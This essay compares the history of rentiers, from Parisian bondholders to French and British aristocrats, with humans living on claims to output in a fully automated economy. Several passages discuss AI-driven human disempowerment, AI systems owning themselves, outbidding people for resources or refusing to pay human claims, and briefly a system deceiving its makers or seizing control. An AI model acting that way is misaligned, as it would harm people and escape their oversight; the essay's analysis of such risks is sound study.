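# What the history of rentiers implies for people living on returns from AI-run production

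## What a rentier is and what the comparison with an AI-run economy assumes

A rentier is a person who lives mainly on income from ownership or entitlement, without working for it or managing its source. A right to such income is a passive claim. The word "rentier" comes from the French *rente*, the yearly payment on a government bond or annuity. Nineteenth-century Europe had a class of people who lived on these payments, on ground rents and on company shares. The definition also covers a court noble with a royal stipend and a citizen who lives on a share of the country's oil revenue.

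Historians and economists have mostly studied rentiers in connection with inequality. But if AI systems come to do all paid work, nobody will be able to live on wages, and people will have to live on passive claims, most likely shares and public payments. The conditions under which such claims lasted in the past would then matter to nearly everyone.

*Inherited vs Self-Made Wealth* (Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, 2011) used estate tax records to study Paris between 1872 and 1937, and found that rentiers made up only about 10 percent of Parisians but owned about 70 percent of the wealth. To identify rentiers from records, the paper compares what a person owns with what their inheritance would be worth if it had kept earning a return. Anyone who owns less has consumed more than they earned by working, and counts as a rentier. In the paper's example, a Mr Martin inherits €400,000 at 30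 and owns €900,000 at 60. At 4 percent a year the inheritance would have grown to €1,328,000, so he counts as a rentier, even though he has more than twice what he inherited and may have worked all his life. He may not be a rentier in the ordinary sense if his salary covered his everyday bills.

### Rent, interest and one household's income

Economists use "rent" more broadly than for what a tenant pays, to mean any income above what is needed for a resource to be supplied. A building plot in the middle of a city would exist even if its owner received nothing, so whatever the owner receives for the bare site is rent. An ordinary return on capital is different, because somebody had to forgo spending to build the machine or the house and would not have done so for nothing. Capital income is everything people receive because they own things, so it includes both rent and ordinary returns.

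The distinction between the two is clear in theory but hard to apply to an actual income. A hypothetical American couple, for example, does no paid work and lives on $60,000 a year. They receive $20,000, after repairs and fees, from a house they rent out through an agent, $25,000 from company shares and $15,000 from government bonds.

In *Land Price Appreciation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), a US regulator, estimated that land made up 39.9 percent of the value of American single-family homes in 2022. At that share, about $8,000 of the house's $20,000 income pays for the site, which is rent in the strict sense, and $12,000 is the return on the building. This split is uncertain because land's share varies by place. In the median county in the agency's data, the share was only 17.9 percent, which would reduce the site's part to just under $3,600.

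The $12,000 is harder to classify. Over fifty years, such payments lead people to build houses, since nobody would build one without expecting a return. But this house already exists and would still be there if the tenant paid half as much next year, so for that year the income behaves like rent. The economist Alfred Marshall, in *On Rent* (1893), called such income a "quasi-rent". Marshall thought the distinction between rent and interest depends mostly on the length of the period considered, and that land is only the leading case of a much more general phenomenon.

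The dividends are also a mixture, since part of them may reward the funding of new machinery and part may come from a monopoly's high prices. Firms own most of their machines, so there are no rental payments on record that would show the split. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2018), in *What to do with missing payments to factors of production*, added up US payments to labour and estimated payments to capital, compared the sum with GDP, and found a large and unstable remainder. The remainder could be pure profit, the return on investment that statisticians miss (such as staff training), or an error in economists' estimates of what capital costs firms. Karabarbounis and Neiman find the last explanation the most promising but want direct evidence for it. The couple have little hope of separating these sources in their own income when specialists cannot do it for the whole US economy.

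John Maynard Keynes argued in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that interest, such as the couple earn on their bonds, rewards no genuine sacrifice, any more than land rent does. Lenders can charge it because capital is scarce, and Keynes saw no intrinsic reason for capital to stay scarce. Once there was enough, returns would fall until they covered little more than wear, risk and skilled supervision. The "functionless investor" would gradually disappear without a revolution, and the couple would keep their property but lose most of the income from it.

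The distinction between earned and unearned income is still useful, even if the boundary is blurred. Sayer (2020), in *Rentiership, ‘improperty’ and moral economy*, points out that night and day also shade into each other. For Sayer, income is unearned when it rests on control of an asset that already exists, and people are rentiers to the extent that their income is unearned. Money that pays for new technology or infrastructure can bring in an earned return. The English historian R. H. Tawney drew a similar line with his idea of functionless property, which yields income without any service from its owner.

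The difference also affects how safe an income is. Marshall observed that a special tax on a site's natural advantages would do little direct harm to production, whereas a tax on the return to new investment would limit supply. A government that takes more from investors therefore ends up with fewer houses and factories. Under full automation, much would depend on whether anyone still needed human savings. If AI managers reinvested the earnings of AI-run firms and that was enough to build the next generation of machines, payments to human shareholders would not increase production, and all of the couple's income, including dividends, would be rent in the strict sense.

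### The full-automation case and its two versions

The full-automation case assumes a future in which AI systems do all paid work, management and enforcement, while humans hold claims on the output. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) describes humanity in this future as a "rentier class" that contributes little or nothing and lives well because it owns the capital. Beren doubts that such a world would survive competition.

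The case has two versions, and a historical precedent may fit one and not the other. In the first, AI systems obey whoever commands them. A police force of machines then protects the couple's house for as long as its commander wants it to, and the danger to ordinary owners comes from other people, such as a government, a company or a small group with the access codes. In the second, AI systems have goals and holdings of their own. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some might "effectively own themselves". This version need not be violent. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* takes up Beren's comparison with the landowning aristocracies that dominated pre-industrial societies, and imagines humans giving up their monopoly of control and sharing power with AI systems to the benefit of both. But human owners would then live alongside AI owners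 that might save more, learn faster and never die.

Neither version exists in December 2026, and measured by who earns the money, the economy is still far from either. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to the magazine Prospect, and Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US output at around 60 percent, about where it has stood for a century. Humans command the armies and judge cases in the courts, and AI systems legally own nothing. But AI improves month by month, so these facts don't show how much time is left. Wages may not give much warning either. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a path on which wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a formal model in which labour income can survive even as automation nears completion, provided that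 capital grows fast enough, or technology makes the remaining workers productive enough, to offset the shrinking set of human tasks.

### Losing the income and losing the power

Suppose the couple's claims do become their only possible support. They could lose them in three ways.

Expropriation means taking property or ending an entitlement without full compensation, as when the state seizes a house or stops paying on its bonds. Marshall thought a violent confiscation even of pure land rent would be a blunder, because it would shake everyone else's security. This concern protects rentiers only while other owners believe they might be next, so it offers much less protection against selective expropriation, in which one group loses its property while others' property stays secure.

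Dilution can happen without anyone seizing property. The couple still receive their $60,000, but their share of total wealth shrinks because the wealth of other people or AI systems grows faster. Capture occurs when the agents who manage a property divert its income or control from the owner, as when a letting agent pads the repair bills or a fund manager votes the shares in their own interest. Agents can do this because they know more than owners do and have interests of their own, which economists call the principal–agent problem. A constitutional ban on confiscation does not protect owners against dilution or capture.

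People can also lose power and keep their income, at least for a time. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when humans stay rich in absolute terms while AI systems make a growing share of decisions and control a growing share of resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks prosperous, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, similarly distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it. Citizens have more of that control if they own shares than if they receive a basic income, which gives them very little.

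A response to the essay *Give AIs a stake in the future* observes that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent, and cites the European aristocracy. If that is right, people who no longer produce anything may not be able to rely on their votes to protect their dividends indefinitely.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues make the most developed argument for that worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humans could lose their influence step by step, even if each AI system does more or less what its operator asks. Much writing about AI catastrophe instead imagines a decisive moment, in which a system deceives its makers or seizes control.

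The argument starts from how economies, cultures and states have come to serve people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. A government that wants tax revenue has to care whether its people can work, and one that wants soldiers cannot treat their families too badly. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Once machines do the work, it weakens, and so does deliberate influence, since a strike is no threat when nobody needs the strikers' labour.

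Competition drives this process because firms and governments that insist on keeping humans in charge lose ground to those that do not. One part of society also cannot easily rescue another. If AI takes people's wages and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens depend on the state for their living, but the state no longer depends on them for revenue. The problem then moves from the economy into politics, where it may be harder to fix. Kulveit and colleagues propose some countermeasures but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

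The key idea from the history of rentiers is state dependence, the degree to which a government needs the holders of claims for loans, taxes, soldiers or votes. The argument is that this dependence provided much of the protection that owners credited to law. But this is an argument from incentives, and it extrapolates from cases where dependence was weaker, such as governments that live on oil revenue, to an AI-run economy, where dependence would be close to zero.

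Trammell and Ho suspect that this kind of reasoning is too fatalistic. Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly, and these transfers need not stop. They describe how the arrangement could hold among the wealthy, with each paying taxes that support a legal system which forces the others to pay. Pensions do show that people will support others who produce nothing, but pensioners are an easy case. They vote, most taxpayers have old parents and expect to be old themselves, and the officials who send out the money are human too. Pensions don't show whether a state would make such transfers if it needed neither the people who pay nor the people who receive, and Trammell and Ho themselves see why one might want a stronger guarantee.

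### The candidate conditions

Being needed is only one thing that may have kept rentiers' incomes safe. There are six main candidates:

- A useful function: the owner, or the owner's wealth, does something that others would miss.
- An accepted justification: those who could stop or seize the payment believe that the holder is entitled to it, a belief known as legitimacy.
- Control over the paying state: the holders have enough votes, loans or offices to make a government pay.
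- Loyal enforcers: soldiers, police and courts make others honour the claim.
- Honest agents: those who manage the property pass its income on to the owner.
- A tolerable share of output: the payments stay small enough for everyone else to bear.

### What past rentiers can and cannot show

History can test these conditions only roughly, because there are few cases and some share a cause. Piketty and colleagues attribute the decline of the Paris rentiers to a series of outside shocks from the First World War onwards, and reject the idea that it was a natural economic process. The same war ruined bondholders in several other countries, so those countries are not independent pieces of evidence.

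Families that kept their fortunes are also easier to trace than families that lost them. An estate that has stayed in one family for five hundred years has a house and an archive, while the great-grandchildren of a ruined bondholder may not know that their family once had wealth. Tax records reduce this bias because clerks recorded the estates of people who had spent down an inheritance as well as those of people who had built one up. But such records are rare, and Piketty and colleagues knew of no present-day data, for France or any other country, detailed enough to repeat their calculation.

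The historical cases are too few, and their records too unevenly preserved, to estimate the probability that human claims on AI production would last. But one well-documented counterexample is enough to refute the belief that some condition always protects an income, or that no income survives without that condition. Studying a single case closely can also show how the protection worked, and so what would have to be true for it to work again.

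The last difficulty with the comparison would remain even if the historical records were perfect. Every past rentier depended on other people to farm the land, keep the accounts and guard the door. Kulveit and colleagues note that even history's worst regimes relied on people, and that this reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down regimes that failed to meet their basic needs. Wages, a family nearby and the opinion of neighbours gave a guard reasons to stay loyal to an idle landlord. Applying that case to automated guards requires assuming that something in the machines, or in whoever commands them, would replace those reasons for loyalty.

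## Aristocracies that kept their privileges after they stopped governing

European nobles once judged disputes, raised troops and kept order, and they received dues and exemptions in return. Many later stopped governing but kept these privileges. They are therefore a good test of whether a passive income can last only if its recipients perform a useful function, which seems the most obvious condition.

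The argument that it cannot has three steps:

1. People tolerate a group's privileges because the group provides services in return.
2. When the services end and the privileges continue, the people who pay grow resentful.
3. Their resentment eventually brings the privileges down.

A privilege here is a right that the law grants to some people and denies to others, such as exemption from a tax. Aristocrats also had ordinary property, such as fields or bonds that anyone could buy. The argument could be right about their privileges but wrong about their property.

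### The French nobility before 1789

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French politician and historian of noble birth, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856). He wanted to explain why the revolt against feudalism broke out in France, where feudal burdens were lighter than in most of Germany. Many German peasants were still serfs, while many French peasants owned their land. But ownership made the remaining dues more irritating, because they now came out of the peasant's own harvest. French lords also no longer did much in return. Royal officials called intendants, each in charge of a province, had taken over taxes, roads, the militia and poor relief, and the lord was just the most prominent resident of his village.

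Tocqueville describes a French peasant who spends his savings on a small field. The peasant owes a fee on the purchase to neighbours who have as little say in public affairs as he does. They charge him a toll on his way to market, make him use their mill and their oven, and hunt across his crops. A German lord might take more, but he also ran the district, so his rights seemed less strange. Tocqueville concluded that abolishing half of the medieval system had made people hate the other half far more.

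French nobles also escaped the *taille*, the main direct tax. *Alexis de Tocqueville, The Old Regime and the French Revolution*, a set of University of Oregon teaching notes, describes a country of inward-looking groups united by little except the monarchy. Nobles who rarely dealt with their neighbours on public business would have had few allies when those neighbours turned against them.

Tocqueville wrote that English aristocrats accepted heavy taxes so that they could go on governing, while French aristocrats clung to their tax exemption as a consolation for having stopped. The historian Hippolyte Taine drew the same contrast a generation later in *England compared to France*. He thought French nobles were useless in their own districts but could still have been useful in national government, as English lords and squires were. Seats in Parliament let these lords and squires control public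 money and stop the king from overspending.

The French case fits the argument, but only after a long delay. Louis XIV's ministers had made the intendants a permanent part of provincial government by the late seventeenth century, so nobles kept collecting dues for about a hundred years after losing most of their local power. If resentment can take a century to have an effect, the argument is hard to refute. The dues might also have lasted longer if the state had not been close to bankruptcy and bread had not been expensive in 1789.

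The revolutionaries abolished the tax exemptions and the dues. They at first promised compensation for many of the dues, and from 1793 offered none. But nobles who neither emigrated nor were convicted by the revolutionary courts mostly kept their ordinary land.

### British aristocrats as trustworthy servants

In *A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy* (2009), the economist Douglas Allen explains the British case without appealing to resentment. He argues that from about 1550 to 1880 aristocrats were valuable to the Crown because it could trust them, and that they eventually gave up power voluntarily.

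The Crown had a severe principal–agent problem. If a county sent in little tax, the harvest might have failed or the collector might have stolen the money, and nobody in London could tell which. David Friedman, in *History, Institutions and Economics*, describes three ways to deal with this. A ruler can pay salaries and dismiss bad officials, which requires identifying them. A ruler can give officials a stake in the results, as the navy did by letting captains keep part of the value of captured ships. Or a ruler can appoint people who would lose a great deal if they lost the ruler's trust.

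In Allen's theory, aristocrats qualified for this kind of trust by putting their wealth into "hostage capital", meaning investments that would lose most of their value if they fell out of favour. They built country houses in isolated places and surrounded them with land meant for show. They put their estates under a strict settlement, a legal arrangement that kept the land intact for the eldest son. They learned Latin, Greek and good manners, and gave up trade. Panickssery's *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital* quotes Allen's figure that 72 percent of English peers' children went to one of four schools in the second half of the eighteenth century. People who had spent a fortune this way could not easily go back to being merchants, so disgrace would ruin them, and the Crown could therefore trust them with lucrative offices.

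Better measurement, through reliable clocks, faster transport and standard weights, then let governments check on officials directly and hire salaried staff. Trade and industry also began to pay better, which made it more costly to tie up a fortune in parkland. Aristocrats lost their function, but the change didn't require taking their wealth, and Friedman notes that they stayed rich on what past offices had earned them. *A Theory of Aristocracy*, by Sng, Che and Quah, models a similar change, in which regimes prefer administrators with a stake in the regime until better transport and better ways of spotting talent favour appointment on merit.

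The idea of a bond is the least convincing part of the theory. Friedman asks why the Crown would want aristocrats to waste money on parks and learning Greek when it could have asked them to donate a warship. Rich people like to show off anyway, and a local leader who had to entertain the county could use a big house. One of Panickssery's readers objects that a severe penalty is useless if nobody can tell good work from bad. That goes too far, since a king who cannot judge a single voyage can still notice that his navy keeps losing. William Shughart, who reviewed Allen's book *The Institutional Revolution* for the Independent Institute, complains that Allen assumes salaried officials are more efficient and less political than the people they replaced.

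Hiring records give some support to Allen's point about measurement. In *The dynamics of institutional change*, Brufal (2026) collected data on nearly 10,000 people who joined the British civil service between 1864 and 1875. Before 1870, more than 99 percent got in through some form of patronage, meaning they needed a nomination from somebody with influence. An 1870 order imposed competitive exams on most departments but not all, so Brufal could compare the two groups. After the order, recruits to reformed departments were 34 to 40 percentage points less likely to have come in through patronage than recruits to unreformed ones. As Allen would expect, exams spread furthest in routine jobs, where departments thought a test predicted performance well.

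But patronage still supplied roughly 30 to 50 percent of recruits each year after the reform, and well-connected departments used its loopholes more. Although these recruits were clerks, not peers, this doesn't look like a voluntary retreat.

### Formal power and de facto power

*Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) offers a general explanation of why practice can change much less than the rules. Formal, or *de jure*, power, such as a vote or a seat in the House of Lords, comes from political institutions. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to act together. An elite that loses de jure power can spend money to gain more de facto power.

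In their model, landowners and workers compete in every period over how the labour market will work, and landowners want to hold wages down. Democracy gives workers more power, but landowners can spend money on lobbying, bribes or paramilitaries. Suppose democracy adds ten units to the workers' power. If influence costs landowners the same per unit as before, and winning is worth as much to them, they will buy ten more units, and their chance of winning will be unchanged. They can do this because they are a small group, which can organise more easily than a large one.

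Acemoglu and Robinson regard this exact cancellation as a special case. Landowners recover only part of their lost power if democracy restrains private force, and democracy can become permanent if it gives citizens a large enough advantage. Their examples include the American South, where slavery ended with the Civil War but large plantations and cheap labour continued. Planters and their allies kept Black workers from voting, made it hard for them to move away and used violence against them. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe a "captured democracy", in which elections continue for a long time while the economic rules favour the old elite.

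A group can therefore lose its offices and keep its income, as long as the income buys enough influence to protect it. But Acemoglu and Robinson expect an elite to recover its position only if reform leaves the source of its wealth in place, as when the Southern planters kept their land after emancipation.

### What happened to Britain's peers

British peers allow a closer test, because historians can follow both their offices and their fortunes. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) describes the two declining together from the late 1870s. In the 1870s, about 80 percent of British and Irish land belonged to roughly 7,500 families, according to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books. Men from noble or gentry families held 394 of the 652 seats in the House of Commons in 1880. Then cheap American wheat arrived while British farmers were suffering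 bad harvests and disease in their herds, and land values collapsed.

In 1909 David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor, proposed a supertax and new land taxes to pay for warships and old-age pensions. The House of Lords rejected the budget. Lloyd George asked why the elected Commons should give way to five hundred "ordinary men chosen accidentally from among the unemployed", a joke that anticipated Tawney's moral case against functionless property. After the Parliament Act of 1911, the Lords could no longer veto taxes and could only delay most other laws. Between the wars, barely a tenth of MPs came from landed families. Peers also lost control of local affairs and, more gradually, of the civil service.

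*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) traces the wealth of hereditary peers over 160 years using all the available probate grants, which are issued when a dead person's estate is settled and record what it was worth. Earlier historians had relied heavily on the great families, which left the most papers. Bond and Morton adjusted the values for both prices and the growing wealth of the average person, which helps show whether peers had become poorer or other people had become richer.

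They found that peers' average wealth did not fall during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, either in real terms or relative to the rest of the country. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. *The British aristocracy*, an article in The Conversation on the same research, puts their average wealth, in today's money, at over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis. The recovery began in the 1980s and has returned peers to Victorian levels of wealth in real terms, but not relative to everyone else.

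The main weakness of the data is that Bond and Morton left out settled wealth, the property tied up in family settlements and trusts. They argue that this makes it harder to show that peers stayed rich, since the missing property could only add to the peers' fortunes. This is reasonable when measuring how rich peers were, but not when measuring the effect of the agricultural depression. Most of the great estates were under settlement, so the figures omit much of the land whose value was falling. Before the 1890s, probate values did not include land at all.

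The records do show that peers' other wealth held up. In *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, Mark Rothery found the same for the gentry of Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire, and attributed it to their move out of land into safer investments. But Rothery, like Bond and Morton, measured only unsettled personal wealth, so his study cannot fill the gap in their data. Cannadine may be right that the depression hurt landed estates, even if it did not make their owners poor.

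### Why the money outlasted the offices

The average peer's recorded wealth held up for about thirty years after the Lords lost their veto, and even longer after landed families began to lose control of the Commons. Some of this delay arises because probate records show wealth at death, so a peer who died in 1950 may have lost his money in the 1920s. Governments had also given titles to businessmen who were much richer than the older landed peers. Bond and Morton found that the newcomers' wealth hid a decline between the wars, so the older families started losing wealth sooner than the average suggests.

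Even so, losing office did not quickly ruin the aristocrats. In a 1941 passage that Panickssery quotes, George Orwell still complained of a "functionless class, living on money that was invested they hardly knew where". He called them parasites, but they still had their investments.

When peers lost much of their wealth, they lost it mainly to war and taxes that hit all rich people. The top tax rate on inherited estates rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent after the First World War and 80 percent after the Second. In *Where Is the Middle Class?*, Neil Cummins used the records of every death and probate in England from 1892 to 1992 and found that the richest 1 percent's share of wealth fell from 73 to 20 percent. The true fall was smaller, because families hid more wealth as taxes rose. In other work, which Bond and Morton cite, Cummins attributes 20 to 32 percent of the decline among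 the richest Britons to hidden wealth.

Bond and Morton also found that families with newer titles, most of them from business, lost more wealth than the older landed families, until the difference between them disappeared. They conclude that outside events caused the aristocracy's decline, rather than its own peculiarities. This is persuasive about land and snobbery, but it tells us less about whether a lack of useful work contributed. By 1945 a brewer's titled grandson could be as idle as a duke, so the comparison is largely between two kinds of rentier.

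Losing office may also have done the peers little harm until wartime governments needed a great deal of money. A House of Lords with its old veto might then have blocked an 80 percent tax on estates, or at least bargained it down. The probate records cannot settle this, because they cannot show what would have happened to estates if the peers had kept their veto through two world wars.

The peers' de facto power seems to have been enough to soften the taxes but not to prevent them. They slowly learned to pass estates to their sons before death and to put property into private companies. Their recovery began in the 1980s, under a government that cut the top tax rates for everyone, and didn't depend on regaining their offices. The New York Review of Books notes that Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had removed almost the last aristocratic influence from her cabinet.

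Unlike French nobles, British peers had also paid taxes like everyone else and drew most of their income from land and shares that anyone could buy. A government that confiscated a duke's shares would have alarmed other shareholders. Irish landlords had less of this protection, because many of their tenants saw them as a foreign group. British governments lent tenants the money to buy out many of these landlords, and others lost their property during the civil war of the 1920s. Neither outcome spread to landowners in England. In both France and Ireland, the owners who lost most were those whose claims others could attack without risking their own property.

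### What would have to be true under full automation

British peers remained useful in some ways after they stopped governing. They paid taxes, their savings helped to fund companies and government loans, and many of their sons died as officers in the first two years of the First World War. Under full automation, humans would perform no service. AI systems would govern and fight, and AI-run firms might fund their own investment. The British example therefore shows that income can survive the loss of one important function, but not that it can survive the loss of all of them.

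Whether resentment would matter depends on who pays. If AI systems obey the people who command them, there may be no equivalent of the French peasant who hands over part of his harvest, though those people could still decide that dividends for millions of idle shareholders were a waste. If AI systems have goals and holdings of their own, they would be in much the same position as Tocqueville's peasant, paying neighbours who play no part in running the district, but they would have far better means of refusing.

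The British experience would carry over only if whoever controls the AI systems held their own wealth under the same law as ordinary human owners, and could not cancel human claims without putting that wealth at risk. A payment reserved for humans would not meet this condition, because a government could abolish it, as the French revolutionaries abolished feudal dues, and leave all other property alone.

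## How unearned income was justified and why the justifications weakened

British peers stayed rich long after they had stopped governing, so performing a useful function cannot be the only thing that protects an income. Legitimacy, the belief that the holder is entitled to the income, may also protect it. Defenders of property have mostly given four reasons why people may deserve income they do not work for: labour created the property, the owner put off spending, the owner looks after the property for everyone's benefit, or society gains when parents can provide for their children. Each reason fits some owners well, and critics often accepted the reason but pointed to owners it did not fit.

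### Labour and the problem of land

The English philosopher John Locke wanted to explain how anyone could own part of an earth that God had given to everyone. In *Of Property*, a chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he started from the premise that people own themselves and therefore their labour. On this view, someone who gathers acorns in a common forest, or clears and ploughs a field, has mixed labour with the acorns or the land and may keep them without asking the rest of humanity. Locke added that enclosing land also helps other people, because ten cultivated acres feed as many as a hundred wild ones.

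Locke set two limits on acquiring property. People had to leave "enough, and as good" for others, and could take no more than they could use before it spoiled. Money loosened the second limit, since gold does not rot and people had agreed to value it. Locke also counted "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own property, so a person could acquire things through someone else's labour. His theory could therefore justify a good deal of rentier income.

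Income from land was the hardest to justify, because nobody had made the land. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why landowners grew richer. Suppose three plots yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of grain for the same labour and capital. While the best land is plentiful, nobody pays to use it. As the population grows, farmers have to plough the worst plot too, and grain must then sell for enough to cover their costs there. A farmer on the best plot has the same costs but 20 more quarters to sell at that price. Other farmers would gladly take over the plot, so the landlord can charge all 20 as rent without having done anything except own it while the population grew.

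John Stuart Mill observed in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that landowners were the only large class whose claim on output came from owning something nobody had produced. He wrote that landlords grow richer "as it were in their sleep", and asked what wrong they would have suffered if society had always reserved the right to tax the increase (the passage is reproduced on the website Wealth and Want). Mill would have exempted the value that land already had and taxed only future rises. The American journalist Henry George rejected that exemption in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) and wanted to tax away nearly all ground rent, without compensation, and abolish other taxes. *Mill's Principles of Political Economy*, a commentary on the land-tax chapters, treats Mill as the direct link between Ricardo's theory and George's programme.

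These writers all accepted Locke's premise and used it to distinguish the site from the building on it. They held that the building belonged to whoever had paid for it, so a factory owner could agree with their whole argument.

### The land taxes of 1909

Lloyd George's budget, which the Lords finally passed in April 1910 after an election, enacted something very close to Mill's proposal. Officials had to value every plot in the United Kingdom as it stood on 30 April 1909. When an owner later sold the land, let it on a long lease or died, the state took a fifth of the rise in the site's value since that date, after a small allowance. Landlords also owed a tenth of what they gained when a lease ended, owners of undeveloped building land paid a small yearly charge, and owners of mineral rights paid 5 percent of their income from them. Land worth no more than its farming value was mostly exempt.

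The land taxes failed. Working out what each site would be worth without its buildings took years, landowners challenged the valuers in court, and the taxes cost more to administer than they raised. Parliament repealed all of them except the mineral duty in 1920, when Lloyd George was prime minister, leading a mainly Conservative coalition. The supertax from the same budget and the tax on inherited estates survived, and neither required anyone to decide which part of a fortune its owner had earned.

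The critics of landlords won the argument for long enough to pass a law, but the law did not last, partly because measuring unearned gains took so much labour. Owners could not count on that obstacle under full automation, because AI systems could value every plot in a country cheaply and keep the figures up to date.

### Saving, waiting and Keynes's forecast

Owners of capital had a better defence than owners of land, because somebody had to give something up before a machine could exist. The economist Nassau Senior set out this defence in his *Statement of the Four Elementary Propositions of the Science of Political Economy* (1836). He argued that if people consumed everything as they produced it, they would have no tools and would barely survive. He called the decision to hold back "abstinence", thought it one of the most painful things a person can do, and held that profit is to abstinence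 as wages are to labour.

The defence of profit as a reward for abstinence assumes that the person who receives the profit made the sacrifice. In *Political Economy*, Senior conceded that profit no longer differs from rent once the capital passes by gift or inheritance to someone whose abstinence did not create it. This concession greatly weakens the argument as a defence of rentiers, since many of them are heirs.

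Ferdinand Lassalle, a German socialist, ridiculed the idea that profit is a wage for abstinence. *Ferdinand Lassalle on the Wages of Abstinence* (Bruenig, 2016) quotes the 1864 passage in which he pictures Europe's "ascetic millionaires" standing on pillars like starving holy men, each holding out a plate for his wages, with Baron Rothschild as the chief penitent.

Alfred Marshall responded in *Principles of Economics* (1890). He admitted that some of the greatest savers live in luxury and proposed to speak of "waiting" instead of "abstinence". A millionaire who invests money that he could have spent is waiting, however much he still spends on himself. Marshall added that for this purpose it did not matter whether the money came from work, inheritance or fraud. His account explains why borrowers pay interest, since few people would save much without it, but it gives up most of the moral justification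 because it does not show that a particular lender deserves the money. Marshall also described a world in which many people want to save and few can offer a safe use for the savings. Savers would then have to pay somebody to look after their wealth, and the interest rate would be negative.

Keynes attacked the remaining justification, that society needed rich people's savings. He argued that unless the economy is at full employment, thrift holds back investment, because people who spend less give firms less reason to build. He also thought that institutions already saved more than enough. He concluded that one of the chief social justifications for great inequality of wealth had gone. His forecast that the rentier would gradually disappear followed from a separate argument about interest. He hoped that capital could lose its scarcity value "within one or two generations".

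Ninety years later, rentiers still exist. For about three decades after the Second World War, low interest rates and inflation did erode the income of British and American bondholders. Rates then rose sharply before falling again. By 2020, the Bank of England's main rate was 0.1 percent and investors were paying to lend to the German government, much as Marshall had imagined. Yet Sayer describes those forty years of falling rates as the return of the rentier.

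Falling interest rates enrich people who already own assets and hurt people who are starting to save. A bond that pays £40 a year for ever is worth £1,000 when the interest rate is 4 percent and £2,000 when it is 2 percent. Keynes's forecast covered only capital, and he allowed that land might be scarce for intrinsic reasons. Sayer's list of things that yield rent includes natural resources, intellectual property and online platforms. Their owners can charge for access however cheap machines become.

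Keynes's forecast assumed more or less continuous full employment and a state that controlled much of the country's investment. Few rich countries sustained either, so the theory that abundant capital earns little may still be right. But if AI systems made machines abundant, the income might move to whoever owned the land, energy and minerals.

### Stewardship and inheritance

An older tradition justified landowners by their duties. They held their estates as a kind of trust, on condition that they managed them for the good of others. Tawney (1920), in *The Acquisitive Society*, takes his examples from the Cecils, who served Elizabeth I and James I. Neither William Cecil nor his son Robert would have understood the idea that an owner could draw an income and owe nothing. William urged the Crown to stop landlords from evicting tenants and proposed a maximum amount of property for each class.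 Robert got a law passed that forced landlords to build cottages.

A conditional justification holds only while owners behave as it requires. Tawney thought modern owners had kept the rights and quietly dropped the condition. In *The Acquisitive Society* he complains that people had come to regard such rights as absolute property and no longer as a "conditional trust".

Tawney used the traditional defence of property against its modern owners. In Locke's time, he argued, property consisted largely of land and tools that the owners used themselves, so a law that protected property also protected work. By 1920 it consisted mostly of shares, ground rents and royalties, which people valued because they involved no work. Tawney ranked nine kinds of property, from payment for personal services at one end to mineral royalties at the other. He called property at the royalties end functionless property,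 and the economist J. A. Hobson had called it "improperty". Interest falls in the middle, because somebody must bear the cost of providing capital under any system, even if the person who collects the interest does no work.

Tawney also made a prediction when he wrote that "few functionless aristocracies have survived", but the recovery of British peers' wealth since the 1980s counts against it. He was better at showing that an old defence no longer fitted than at predicting what would happen to the people who had relied on it.

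One defence of inheritance covers even the idle heir. Marshall thought family affection was the main motive for saving, and pointed out that people who retire seldom spend more than the income from their savings, preferring to leave the savings intact for their families. On this view, the heir's income is justified, whether or not the heir deserves it, as long as parents would work and save less if they could not pass on their wealth.

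Keynes accepted that incentives could justify some inequality of income, but noted that some of these justifications did not apply equally to inheritance. Full automation would further weaken the argument that inheritance gives parents a useful incentive to work and save. If parents' work and savings added nothing to output, society would gain nothing by rewarding them, and the heir's income would have no purpose beyond pleasing the family.

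### When other people stop believing, and when owners do

A justification for unearned income can fail when other people stop believing it and attack the income, or when the owners stop believing it and defend the income less fiercely.

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), the English-born revolutionary Thomas Paine wrote that the "superstitious awe" that once surrounded wealth was passing away in all countries. When people feel disgust at the sight of a rich man's carriage, he argued, they begin to ask what right he has to it, and his property is in danger.

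But people can stop believing in a justification and still keep paying rentiers. Thomas Piketty opens *Capital and Ideology* by claiming that every society must justify its inequalities. Morgan (2021), in *Inequality and Legitimacy*, objects that Piketty studies this mainly from the side of the dominant classes and never settles whether poorer people accept the arrangement because they are persuaded, fear punishment, or follow convention. Sayer leans towards convention, on the grounds that people question whether a new arrangement is fair but stop once they are used to it. "Unearned income" used to be an insult, but most people now see it as a tax category.

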